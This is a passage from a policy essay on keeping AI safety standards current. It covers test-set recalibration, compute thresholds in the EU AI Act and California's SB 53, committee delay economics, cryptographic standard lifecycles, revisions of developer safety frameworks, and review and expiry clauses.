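Now suppose the best models start solving 90% of the tasks. The institute adds harder tasks and leaves the core unchanged. But if the threshold was a score of 60% on the old set, the same score means something different on the new set. The institute can deal with this by running three older models on both sets and comparing the scores.

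| | Old test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 15% |
| Model B | 50% | 30% |
| Model C | 70% | 45% |

On the old set, 60% is halfway between the scores of models B and C, so the equivalent on the new set is halfway between 30% and 45%, or 37.5%. This conversion works only if both sets measure much the same ability. If model A beat model C on the new set, the institute would have good reason to think they don't, and the panel would have to choose a new threshold from other evidence.

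The annex would need to change if a trial showed that models scoring just below the threshold already give novices substantial help with a dangerous task. The panel could then lower the threshold without changing the tasks or the core. The committee could let the panel lower a threshold immediately for up to six months, but require the full comment period before the panel raises one. Developers would then have less chance to push through a sudden relaxation, and a mistaken emergency limit would expire without another vote.

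Some problems would still require a slow revision of the core. If developers began hiring testers who also sold them consulting services, the committee might have to rewrite its definition of independence. It could avoid part of that work by putting the general rule in the core and listing prohibited business relationships in the annex.

### Training-compute thresholds

Training compute thresholds show how a number can become outdated sooner than the duty attached to it. The European Commission's *Article 51* states that under the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ exceeds only the European threshold.

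Lawmakers like these thresholds because developers can estimate the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test. For most language models, a common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (essentially its weights) on 17 trillion tokens (the pieces of text it learns from) takes about 10²⁵ operations.

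The threshold weakens as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a developer could match a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations with 1.25 × 10²⁴, and the new model would fall well below the threshold.

Meanwhile, cheaper and faster chips let developers train larger models. If the biggest training runs grow fourfold each year, they will be 64 times larger after three years. A regulator would then have to cut the threshold to 1.25 × 10²⁴ to keep covering the same level of ability, or raise it to 6.4 × 10²⁶, 512 times as high, to cover only the leading models. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which of these aims the threshold serves before they can update it.

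Computation at run time can also raise a model's success rate, through longer reasoning or repeated attempts, but it doesn't count towards the model's training total. Adjusting the training threshold can't fix this, because two users of the same model may apply very different amounts of computation to a task.

The AI Act gives the Commission several ways to respond. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. It must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators, which could take account of run-time computation. It can designate an individual model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after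 a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

In California the number is part of the law's definition of a frontier model, so only the legislature can change it. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates each year, starting by 1 January 2027. The European arrangement is closer to the divided standard, because its lasting condition is a model's capabilities, and the number is only a replaceable basis for presuming that a model has them.

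The Commission still has to use its power to change the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, but the text in force on 27 July still had the original 10²⁵. The number became more important on 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A standards committee that adopts a compute threshold could require its panel to publish a decision on the number every year, even if the panel leaves it unchanged.

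## Getting a standards committee to finish in time

Splitting a standard moves the fast-changing parts elsewhere, but the committee still has to agree on the core. The default votes and comment periods for an ISO standard take 38 weeks, yet SC 42 needed more than three years for its AI vocabulary. Committees spend most of the remaining time drafting and arguing, and some of the arguments only settle who will profit from the standard, without improving the text.

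### When to stop improving a draft

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) models a committee whose members each sponsor a rival proposal. In every round, members bear the cost of taking part and may improve their proposals. The member with the best proposal then asks the others to accept it, and can offer concessions such as a cheap patent licence. If anyone refuses, the committee starts another round.

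Some delay is worthwhile because proposals improve. Suppose two members, A and B, score drafts of a safety test from 0 to 100, and A has the best draft so far, with a score of *x*. In another month B could write a new draft, equally likely to get any score in that range, but the month would cost each member 2 points. The expected improvement is

(100 − *x*)² / 200

which equals 2 when *x* is 80. The committee should therefore continue while the best draft scores below 80, and then stop.

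Now suppose the member whose draft wins also gets a private benefit worth 10 points, perhaps because its own models already pass the test it proposes. When A's draft scores 80, B has a 20% chance of writing a better one, so another month is worth an extra 2 points to B. Without a concession, B holds out until A's draft scores about 88. A would lose the 2 points B would gain, so A would give B a concession worth 2 points to stop at 80. But if A must give up two points for each point B receives, A would have to give up 4 points to avoid losing 2. B then holds out until A's draft scores about 83.

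Simcoe proves that the search lasts too long only if winning brings private benefits and concessions involve a loss. The extra time may still produce a better standard, judging by the higher scores in the example. But if members reach agreement by adding everyone's favourite features, the result may just be more complicated.

### What commercial interest did to the IETF

*Delay and de jure standardization* (Simcoe, 2006) reports that 21 people attended the IETF's first meeting in 1986, and that its meetings regularly drew more than 2,000 by 2001. The private sector's share of participants rose from about half in 1993 to over 80% in 2001.

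Simcoe tested the model on drafts submitted to IETF working groups from 1993 to 2003. Commercially important subjects may also be technically harder, which would slow a group even if nobody was fighting over the result. To separate the two effects, Simcoe compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes for information or experiment without endorsing them. The same groups write both kinds and put them through the same review, but firms have little reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow. Standards took 774 days on average, and the other documents took 595.

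Simcoe measured what share of the email domains on each group's mailing list were commercial, and called this the "suit-to-beard ratio". Each additional percentage point added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. The share rose by 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of 234 days, or about eight months.

That figure depends on the method. Comparing documents from the same working group gives 5.4 days per point. Correcting for standards that may have turned into informational documents during review gives 12.3, with a wide margin of error. The total delay could be from five months to a year. Even so, commercial conflict explains only part of the wait, since documents with little at stake took about three-quarters as long as standards.

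Standards with academic or non-profit authors took three to six months longer, again relative to the other documents. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to trade. A company can concede on one standard in return for support on another, but a university researcher who works on only one or two can't. This result is less certain because the estimate comparing documents within working groups was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

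The data are more than 20 years old, but they probably understate the problem for AI safety. The commercial effect was larger for internet applications, where technology was changing faster, than for the lower layers of the network. Internet companies also needed a common standard to sell their products, so they lost money while they argued. An AI developer that expects a safety standard to raise its costs gains from every month of delay. In the earlier example of a test that gives protection worth $10 million a year, eight months of delay would cost the public about $6.7 million.

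### Holding out and breaking deadlocks

Delay can also reveal which proposal is better. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models two firms that each know the quality of their own proposal but not the other's. They can't compromise or pay each other, so each holds out until one gives in, which economists call a war of attrition. A firm with a better proposal gains more from winning and waits longer, so the better proposal wins.

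The price of this screening depends on vested interest, *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*, where *W* is the winner's payoff for a given quality and *L* is the loser's. Suppose quality *q* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A firm gives in when delay has reduced the value of a standard to

(1 − *q*²)*ᵛ*

of its original value. If the winner gets twice as much as the loser, *v* is 1, and a firm with a quality of 0.6 waits until 36% of the value has gone. If *v* is 0.5, it gives in after a loss of 20%.

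The committee could avoid the wait by tossing a coin at the start. It could also let the firms hold out for a while and then have a neutral party choose at random. The table uses Farrell and Simcoe's formulas to show the expected quality of the winning proposal in this example, out of 100, after allowing for the value lost to delay.

| Winner's payoff compared with loser's | Wait until one firm gives in | Toss a coin at the start | Neutral party steps in at the best time |
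|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 67 | 50 | 67 |
| 1.5 times | 59 | 50 | 60 |
| Twice | 53 | 50 | 57 |
| Three times | 46 | 50 | 55 |

The neutral party does well by tossing a coin, even if it knows nothing about the proposals, because firms with the weakest proposals give in early. If both firms are still holding out by then, both proposals are probably good, and choosing the worse one does less harm than waiting. But if the neutral party sets the deadline too late, some firms that would have given in will wait for the coin toss instead.

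A committee can also reduce vested interest by requiring members to license their patents on reasonable terms, or by starting before firms have built products around their own proposals. If it starts early, though, members know less about what will work. It could also include competing proposals as options, as the OSI committee did, but a developer could then choose whichever safety test was easier for its models.

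Farrell and Simcoe expect little benefit from committees meeting more often, because firms would still need to hold out just as long to show which proposal is better. The IEC's experience fits this. It reported an average development time of 87 months in 1991. By 1994 it had cut the time for approval and publication by 60%, but preparation and technical work still took about as long.

A coin toss would be a poor way to choose a safety test. Farrell and Simcoe assume that either proposal is better than none, but a bad safety test can give false assurance. They also measure a proposal's quality by its value to the firms, which may prefer a test that is cheap to pass. And a firm may hold out because it is rich enough to wait, even if its proposal is poor. If a committee is still deadlocked on a fixed date, it could let a government AI security institute choose among the tests that have passed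 the readiness checks. The institute has no model to sell, and it could compare the trial results instead of choosing at random.

### Faster routes through ISO

ISO sets a target time for each new project. In its February list of new projects, ISO/IEC/ITU (2026) put a standard for describing financial contracts on an 18-month track and one for ink and toner specification sheets on a 36-month track. The June list from ISO/IEC/ITU includes a 24-month project on measuring a property of lignin, a component of wood. For an approved project, the default comment and voting periods and publication take 32 weeks in total. That leaves less than 11 months for drafting and answering comments on the 18-month track and almost 29 months on the 36-month track.

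Two other procedures skip some of the stages.

| Route | What it shortens | What scrutiny it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 18-month track | Drafting and discussion, by 18 months compared with the longest track | Members keep all their votes but have less time for trials and objections |
| Publicly Available Specification | The enquiry and final votes, since the committee's participating members can approve the text by a simple majority | Countries outside the committee don't vote, and a large minority can't block the text |
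| Fast-track vote | The working draft and committee draft, since an existing standard goes straight to an enquiry vote | The committee has no chance to reshape the text before countries vote on it |

A Publicly Available Specification suits a testing procedure that the committee expects to replace, because ISO limits its life to six years. ISO used this route in December 2024 for ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles. A fast-track vote makes more sense for a test that several laboratories already use, because their experience can partly make up for the committee work that the fast track skips. Without that experience, the committee would rely on whoever wrote the text.

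### NIST's zero drafts

In March 2025 NIST started a pilot project to do much of the drafting before a standards body takes up a subject. NIST publishes an outline, collects comments from anyone who wants to contribute, and turns them into a "zero draft", which it submits as a proposal for a formal standard. It chose two of four possible subjects, both of which had a body of scientific work to draw on.

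NIST released an outline on testing and evaluation on 29 July 2025, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025). It released a second outline, on documenting datasets and models, that September (NIST, *Extended Outline*, 2025). The first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), came out in July 2026 and covers what developers should tell the public about their models and datasets. The testing document was still an outline at the end of that month. NIST took comments on the documentation draft until 16 September for a further version, possibly the final one, which would then go to a standards body.

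The zero-draft pilot took 16 months to produce one full draft. Even if ISO accepted that draft and used the 18-month track, a standard would be very unlikely to appear before 2028. Zero drafts save time only if they shorten the committee's work by more than the time needed to prepare them, and it is too early to tell whether they do.

The project gives up little formal scrutiny, because the standards body still has to debate and approve the text, and NIST expects the drafts to change at that stage. But NIST decides without a vote which early comments to accept, and a detailed first draft can influence what the body's members later consider open for discussion. The testing draft avoids some of this danger by setting out a general framework instead of specific methods, which should also help it last.

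### Europe's exceptional measures

European standards for the AI Act were due by August 2025. That April, CEN-CENELEC said the work would run into 2026 and that it was taking "extraordinary measures" to speed it up, Euronews (2025) reported. CEN-CENELEC took further measures in the autumn, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

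On 30 September CEN-CENELEC's Technical Board stopped registering new AI projects that the Commission had not requested, until the requested standards had been through the Enquiry stage. This gave experts more time for the overdue work without removing any checks on it. It also delayed work on other subjects, including some that the Board accepted the market needed.

In mid-October the Board asked JTC 21, the European AI committee, to have small groups of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. A small group can agree on wording faster, but the full working groups then get a nearly finished text and only a final round of comments. An organisation that couldn't afford to take part regularly before October had little chance of joining a drafting group.

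The Board also allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard straight after a successful Enquiry, without the usual Formal Vote. CEN-CENELEC said JTC 21 would then address comments from the Enquiry in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication. This saves the time needed to revise the text and hold the vote. However, an error reported during the Enquiry could stay in the published standard, and firms might build on it before the next version arrives. JTC 21 could limit the damage by publishing the known errors with the standard and setting a date for correcting them.

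Several key people involved in the work opposed handing drafts to selected experts, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). ETUC's newsletter also reported concerns in the working groups and said JTC 21's chair had prepared a plan to take them into account.

One result is EN 18286, the quality management standard, which came out in the summer of 2026, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*. On 19 October the Commission announced that it had cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports. But the working group had agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the Board's meeting began, so the small drafting groups did not bring about that agreement. EN 18286 is also a management standard on a subject with established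 practice, so it is weak evidence of whether the same measures will work for drafts on which experts disagree.

### Speed and wide participation

NIST says people ask it for AI standards that are both faster and open to more kinds of expertise, and that doing both at once is especially hard. There is evidence that the two goals conflict. Academic and non-profit authors have faced longer delays at the IETF, and some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees saw newcomers reopen nearly settled questions. JTC 21 has also had many members who were new to drafting standards.

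The theoretical results are more mixed. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, adding sponsors makes the wait longer, because all but one must give in. In the earlier example, if the winner gets twice as much as each loser, going from two proposals to five lowers the expected result from 53 to 42. The best of five proposals is better on average than the best of two, but the added delay outweighs the gain. Simcoe's model suggests that very large committees may do better, because each member has a small chance of winning and so has less reason to hold out.

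In both models, each member sponsors a proposal, but most of the people a wider process brings in do not. A consumer group that points out a missing hazard adds a comment to answer, not a competing draft. Participants with no commercial stake can speed up a decision if the voting rules let them break a deadlock. A committee can therefore invite comments widely while limiting the number of competing drafts, for example by requiring trial results from anyone who proposes a new one after a set date.

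Committee members need to know who has a stake in each proposal. In Europe, someone asked the Commission about CEN-CENELEC's transparency rules and the mix of experts in JTC 21, its AI committee, and later complained to the European Ombudsman about the openness of AI standardisation. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing each expert's employer and funding would take a committee very little time and would help it choose a tie-breaker whom both sides could accept.

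## Planning revision and withdrawal before publication

A committee that publishes a standard quickly will leave some mistakes in it, and even a correct standard will become outdated. The easiest time for members to agree on how to revise or withdraw the standard is before publication, because few firms have built on it by then and nobody knows yet whom a change will hurt.

| Device | How it works | Main risk |
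|---|---|---|
| Review date | The committee must decide by a set day whether to keep the text | Members renew it out of habit |
| Expiry date | The text stops counting on a set day unless the committee acts | No replacement is ready, so protection lapses |
| Trigger | A named event, such as a saturated test, starts a review or suspends a clause | People dispute whether the event has happened |
| Overlap period | The old and new versions both count for a time | Firms pick the easier version |

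Whether a standard has a review date or an expiry date determines who benefits from a veto. If just over a quarter of the votes can block a new text, that minority can keep an old test in force indefinitely when there is only a review date. With an expiry date, it can leave the industry with no test.

### ISO's review and expiry rules

ISO and IEC use both kinds of date. They automatically withdraw a Publicly Available Specification after six years unless the committee has converted it into another kind of document. The same limit applies to an International Workshop Agreement, which is written by an open workshop rather than a committee. A Technical Specification has no such limit, so a committee that publishes one because its subject is still developing can keep confirming it for decades. A committee that wants a test to expire by default should choose one of the six-year documents.

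A new edition of the Directives came into force on 5 October 2026. ISO (2026) told its members that stability dates will replace the older system of scheduled reviews from May 2027. Committees will have to track these dates themselves and print the proposed date on the drafts that countries vote on, so that a country can object if the date is too distant. The new edition also abolished the separate development tracks, including the 18-month one, leaving only the 36-month limit.

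ISO's quick procedures can't update a requirement. A correction can fix an error but not outdated information, and a clarification can only explain the existing text. But a committee can start a revision as soon as the current draft reaches the enquiry stage, and some AI clauses will need that early start. If experts settle a clause in January 2027, it stays valid for 24 months, and a revision takes 18 months, then the revision must start by July 2027, even though the first edition may not come out until January 2028.

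### DES and the missing replacement

Cryptography is the best field for learning about planned revision, because the people trying to break its standards keep getting better at it. The US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in January 1977. IBM had designed it with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), and neither published the reasons for the design.

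A DES key has 56 bits, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. Each extra bit doubles the work. If attackers' computing power doubles every 18 months, each extra bit makes a key last about 18 months longer, so eight more bits would have added about 12 years, as long as nobody found a better attack than trying every key.

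The bureau promised to review DES every five years, and the reviews took place roughly on schedule. The government renewed the standard in 1983, 1988 and 1993, each time because it had no practical alternative. Before the 1988 renewal, the NSA wanted to stop endorsing DES, but banks and other users objected that they had nothing to replace it with, as Bruce Schneier recounts in *Applied Cryptography*.

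NIST began looking for a successor to the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1997. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a non-profit, used a machine costing less than $250,000 to find a DES key in 56 hours. NIST responded in 1999 by allowing DES only in existing systems and recommending Triple DES, which applies DES three times, for new ones. It adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001 and withdrew DES in May 2005, 28 years after its adoption.

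The five-year reviews would have been more useful if somebody had been developing a successor since 1977. An AI committee should arrange for work on the next test before it publishes the first. The 1999 rule is also a good model for an overlap period, because it let existing users move gradually but barred new systems from using the weak standard.

### SHA-1 and replaceable algorithms

SHA-1, which the US government published in 1995, turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Web browsers once used these fingerprints to check that a site's certificate was genuine. Anyone who can create a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint, may be able to pass one off as the other.

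In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues announced a way to find a SHA-1 collision in about 2⁶⁹ steps, roughly 2,000 times fewer than the expected 2⁸⁰. This was still too much work for anyone to carry out, but NIST treated it as a warning. NIST already had a replacement family, SHA-2, and in 2006 it told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures by the end of 2010. It later extended the deadline to the end of 2013.

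Browser makers and the companies that issue web certificates agreed to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates from January 2016. In January 2017, Google's Chrome began rejecting those that remained. A month later, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first actual collision. The web had moved just in time, partly because browser makers could set a date and enforce it. SHA-1 has lasted longer in other uses, and NIST has given agencies until the end of 2030, 25 years after the first warning, to finish moving away from it.

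The IETF turned this kind of experience into design rules. In RFC 7696 (2015), Russ Housley explains "algorithm agility", the ability to move from one algorithm to another without redesigning the protocol. Every message should identify the algorithm it uses, and the list of required algorithms can go in a separate document so that engineers can update it without revising the rest of the standard. Git, a popular system for tracking changes to software, lacked this agility. It appeared two months after Wang's announcement and used SHA-1 to identify every file, so its developers later needed years of work to support another algorithm.

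Housley also warns against keeping too many algorithms. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could trick some browsers and websites into using deliberately weak keys, which software still supported because of American export rules from the 1990s. An AI developer could similarly exploit an overlap period by testing a new model only on the retired test set. Regulators should therefore accept results from that set only for models that developers have already released.

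### What open review caught and missed

Secret review had some value. IBM's designers found a powerful attack in 1974, designed DES to resist it, and kept it secret at the NSA's request until outsiders published it around 1990. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the unexplained parts of the design were protections or deliberate weaknesses, so the secrecy reduced users' trust in DES.

NIST chose its later encryption standards through open competitions, in which anyone could submit or attack a design. It started one in 2016 for methods that would resist quantum computers. In 2022, after about five years of public scrutiny, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke one candidate, SIKE, with an attack that ran in about an hour on a single processor core.

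Rainbow, a quantum-resistant digital signature scheme, was a finalist in the competition's third round. In early 2022 Ward Beullens published an attack that could recover a secret key in about a weekend on a laptop at Rainbow's lowest proposed security level. NIST did not include Rainbow among the methods it selected that July.

The competitions worked in both cases, since the candidates failed before NIST had made either a standard. The cases also show that years of review are a poor measure of security. A committee should record how much skilled effort people and AI models have put into defeating a standard, and how recently. It could pay several teams to try to get a deliberately dangerous model past a safety test. If they all fail, the committee knows only that the test withstood those teams and the models they used.

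The switch to the cryptographic methods that NIST chose shows the value of having a replacement ready. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the older cryptography that protects the internet. In September 2022 the NSA published a timetable, CNSA 2.0, for moving the most sensitive US networks to methods designed to resist such a computer, aiming to finish by 2035. NIST's 2024 draft timetable also allowed until 2035 to abandon the older methods.

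This switch should be easier than the move away from DES. Organisations still have to change their systems, but they don't have to wait for a replacement, because NIST published the new standards in August 2024. Those standards may need replacing too. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rest on related problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, so one mathematical advance could weaken both. NIST has chosen backups that rest on different mathematics. An AI committee could likewise keep a second test ready that wouldn't fail for the same reason as the first.

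### Why frequent updates can hide an outdated standard

A committee can upgrade a standard with a new version that builds on the old one, or replace it with a different standard. *Essential Patents and Standard Dynamics* (Baron, Blind and Pohlmann, 2011) tracked both kinds of change in 6,296 computing and telecommunications standards with 18,476 versions. Fewer than half of the versions from ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent of the AI committee SC 42, stayed in force for more than three years.

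The researchers wanted to know how essential patents affect these changes. A patent is essential if nobody can follow the standard without using the patented invention. Its owner earns fees as long as the standard requires the invention, so the owner has a reason to improve the standard but not to let a rival technology replace it.

A later version of the study covered 3,551 standards. Baron and colleagues grouped the standards by how likely they were to contain such patents, based on features such as technology and length, and then compared standards within each group.

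| Change to standards with essential patents | Expected if patents made no difference | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements | 42 | 21 |
| New versions | 192 | 350 |

In a Cox regression, the method Blind used to study standards' lifetimes, standards with essential patents had a 60% lower replacement rate. Versions of these standards were superseded 41% faster according to the regression table, although the figure in the text is more than 70%. Upgrades postpone replacement for a while, but the replacement rate was still 56% lower after accounting for this. Baron and colleagues suspect that patent owners also resist replacement directly.

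The comparison can't prove this, because firms may declare more patents on commercially important standards, which might have lasted longer anyway. The researchers also counted any withdrawal without a direct successor as a replacement. However, the journal version, *Essential patents and standard dynamics* (Baron, Pohlmann and Blind, 2016), supports their suspicion. It found that replacement was less likely where the patent owners specialised more in the standard's technology and so presumably had more to lose.

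AI safety tests may involve few patents, but a company that sells the test software or trains the auditors has an interest in keeping the current test, as a patent holder would. It may add tasks every month but still oppose switching to a different kind of test. A review should therefore have separate votes on whether to update the standard and whether to replace it, and people who earn money from the current test shouldn't prepare the advice on replacing it.

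### How AI developers revised their frameworks

Company safety frameworks are examples of rules that the organisation bound by them can also rewrite. Anthropic (2026) lists the versions of its framework with their dates and summarises most of the changes. The table compares these versions with the first two of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the first three of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

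| Version | Date | Notable change | Effect on commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promised to pause if safeguards weren't ready | Starting point |
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Extended the time between evaluations from three months to six | Looser |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Tighter |
| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats one security standard must stop | Looser |
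| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the general promise to pause; added public risk reports and safety roadmaps | Both |
| Anthropic 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Tied the AI research threshold to overall progress, not researchers' productivity | Narrower threshold |
| Anthropic 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
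| Anthropic 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear from the summary |
| OpenAI, beta | 18 December 2023 | Tied release and further development to risk levels | Starting point |
| OpenAI 2 | 15 April 2025 | Stopped tracking persuasion; allowed weaker safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones | Looser |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Set thresholds for dangerous abilities | Starting point |
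| Google DeepMind 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Recommended a security level for each threshold | Tighter |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation | Tighter |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It was the policy's eighth revision in under three years and its fifth in 2026. On average, the policy has been revised every four months, which is faster than any ISO committee could revise a standard.

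The largest change was to Anthropic's promise to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original commitment to stop developing and deploying models if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next danger level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In version 3.1, Anthropic said only that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it.

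In return, the risk reports give outsiders more evidence to examine, but a report doesn't stop a release. Counting how many changes are tighter and how many are looser would miss this, because losing one commitment can matter more than adding several procedures.

Developers sometimes have a reasonable explanation for loosening a standard. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late. It said the delay had improved the tests, and it doubled the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. But if capability doubles every four months, it grows 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six. A two-week grace period would have covered the three-day delay while allowing much less growth between evaluations.

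Anthropic also admitted that it had replaced the tasks in its autonomy test with ones it considered better, although its policy could be read as requiring a formal update first. The divided standard avoids this problem by specifying who may replace the tasks.

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. A committee can likewise write a trigger so that extra precautions apply when testers can't rule out a dangerous ability.

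### AIUC-1's quarterly updates

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for such agents. The company launched it in 2025 and updates it every quarter. Certificates last for a year, so four editions can appear during the life of one certificate, but new technical tests at least every three months keep the results current.

In the insurance report discussed earlier, the company's Cristian Trout and colleagues recommend that advisory bodies maintain prescriptive standards for agents and update them as incident trends emerge. Their model is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. Insurers pay for the accidents that a weak standard allows, so they have a reason to tighten it that developers lack.

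That incentive applies only to insured losses. Trout and colleagues accept that society-wide disasters would need other institutions, including government support. A company that earns money from certificates may also hesitate to fail its customers. AIUC-1's quarterly updates keep it current, but the standard is too new for anyone to know whether those updates make agents safer.

### Stopping developers from weakening the rules

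If a developer can rewrite a rule in a week, it can weaken the rule in the week before a new model would violate it. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025 and first applied that standard to a model, Claude Opus 4, eight days later. The change may have been sensible, but outsiders had almost no chance to object before Anthropic applied the standard.

Publishing the reasons for changing a safety policy helps. Anthropic provides marked-up comparisons for many versions of its policy, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. But a developer can publish both after a weaker rule is in use. Approval by an outside body gives stronger protection, provided the developer can't choose or dismiss its members.

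A notice period removes much of the temptation for a developer to weaken a rule to avoid the cost of complying. Suppose complying would cost the developer $100 million, and each week's delay to a new model costs $20 million. If the developer can weaken the rule at once, it saves $100 million. If a weaker rule takes 12 weeks to come into force, waiting for it costs $240 million, so complying is cheaper. In this example, any notice period longer than five weeks is enough.

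A developer could still announce the change long before the model is ready, but then regulators and the public would have time to respond. Stricter rules shouldn't have to wait for the notice period. A revision that loosens one commitment and tightens another, as Anthropic's version 3.0 did, should count as a weakening unless the developer separates the two changes.

Banning all weakening of safety standards would be a mistake, because a developer that can never withdraw a promise will make fewer of them, and some rules turn out to be useless or harmful.

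### A sample review clause

The clause below could go in the core of a standard on testing for dangerous abilities. "The institute" is the government AI security institute that maintains the test set. The numbers are examples, and a committee should adjust them to its own estimates of how fast each part will go out of date.

1. **Review.** The committee shall review this standard every 12 months. It shall vote separately on whether to amend the standard and whether to replace it, and publish its reasons within 30 days. Members who earn income from the current test shall declare it and shall not draft the advice on replacement.
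2. **Next edition.** The committee shall name a group to begin the next edition when this one reaches the enquiry stage.
3. **Expiry.** Each test set expires 12 months after publication. If the institute has no successor ready, developers shall apply the stronger safeguards to every new model until it publishes one.
4. **Triggers.** The institute shall begin a review within 14 days if models from two developers score above 90%, if two laboratories reach different verdicts on the same model, if a model that passed later gives dangerous help, or if testers can't rule out that a model recognised the test. It may suspend the test set during the review, in which case the safeguards in paragraph 3 apply.
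5. **Overlap.** Developers shall use a new test set for every model they release more than 30 days after its publication. Results from the old set remain valid for another 90 days, but only for models already released.
6. **Weakening.** A change that could let a failing model pass takes effect 90 days after the committee publishes it with reasons. It does not apply to any model that failed under the earlier text until an independent laboratory has tested that model again.

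## Timing legal duties that depend on standards

A committee can write expiry dates and overlap periods into its standard, but the legislature decides when firms have a legal duty to do what the standard describes. If the duty starts before the standard is published, firms have to comply without an agreed way to show that they have. If the standard is published long before the duty starts, firms can prepare, but its tests may be out of date by the time firms have to pass them.

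### What changes when a law relies on a standard

Since 1985, EU product laws have set broad "essential requirements" and left most technical detail to harmonised standards. A firm that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities presume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The firm can use another method, but it must then prove that the method satisfies the law, so few firms will choose to.

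The presumption of conformity starts only when the European Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, the standard has no legal effect, as the Commission told the EU's Ombudsman in February 2026. Before citing a standard, officials check whether the text matches the law, whether its tests are reproducible and whether its wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

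A dated reference ties the law to one edition, such as EN 18286:2026, until officials change the reference. An undated reference points to whichever edition is current, so a private committee changes the legal duty whenever it publishes a new one. That would suit a fast-moving field, but legislators can't examine an edition that nobody has written yet, and firms may get no official notice of the change. US federal rules avoid these problems by incorporating only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register has approved.

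The objection has become stronger in Europe since 2016, when the Court of Justice ruled in the James Elliott case that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

The same objection applies to the divided standard for dangerous-capability tests. A law could cite the core by date, but if the core refers to the current test set, anyone who replaces the tasks also changes what the law requires. The objection is weaker if a public institute maintains the test set, because the legislature can openly give the institute that power and limit it. A regulator could instead approve each new test set, but a three-month approval would use up a quarter of the set's 12-month life. The legislature could also require only "suitable" tests and treat the current set as one accepted way to comply. This would be the fastest option, but developers would argue about which other tests are suitable.

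### The AI Act's missed deadlines

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists some of these by use, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts job applications or scores credit. Others are high-risk because they are safety parts of products that the EU already regulates under the laws in Annex I, as in some surgical robots.

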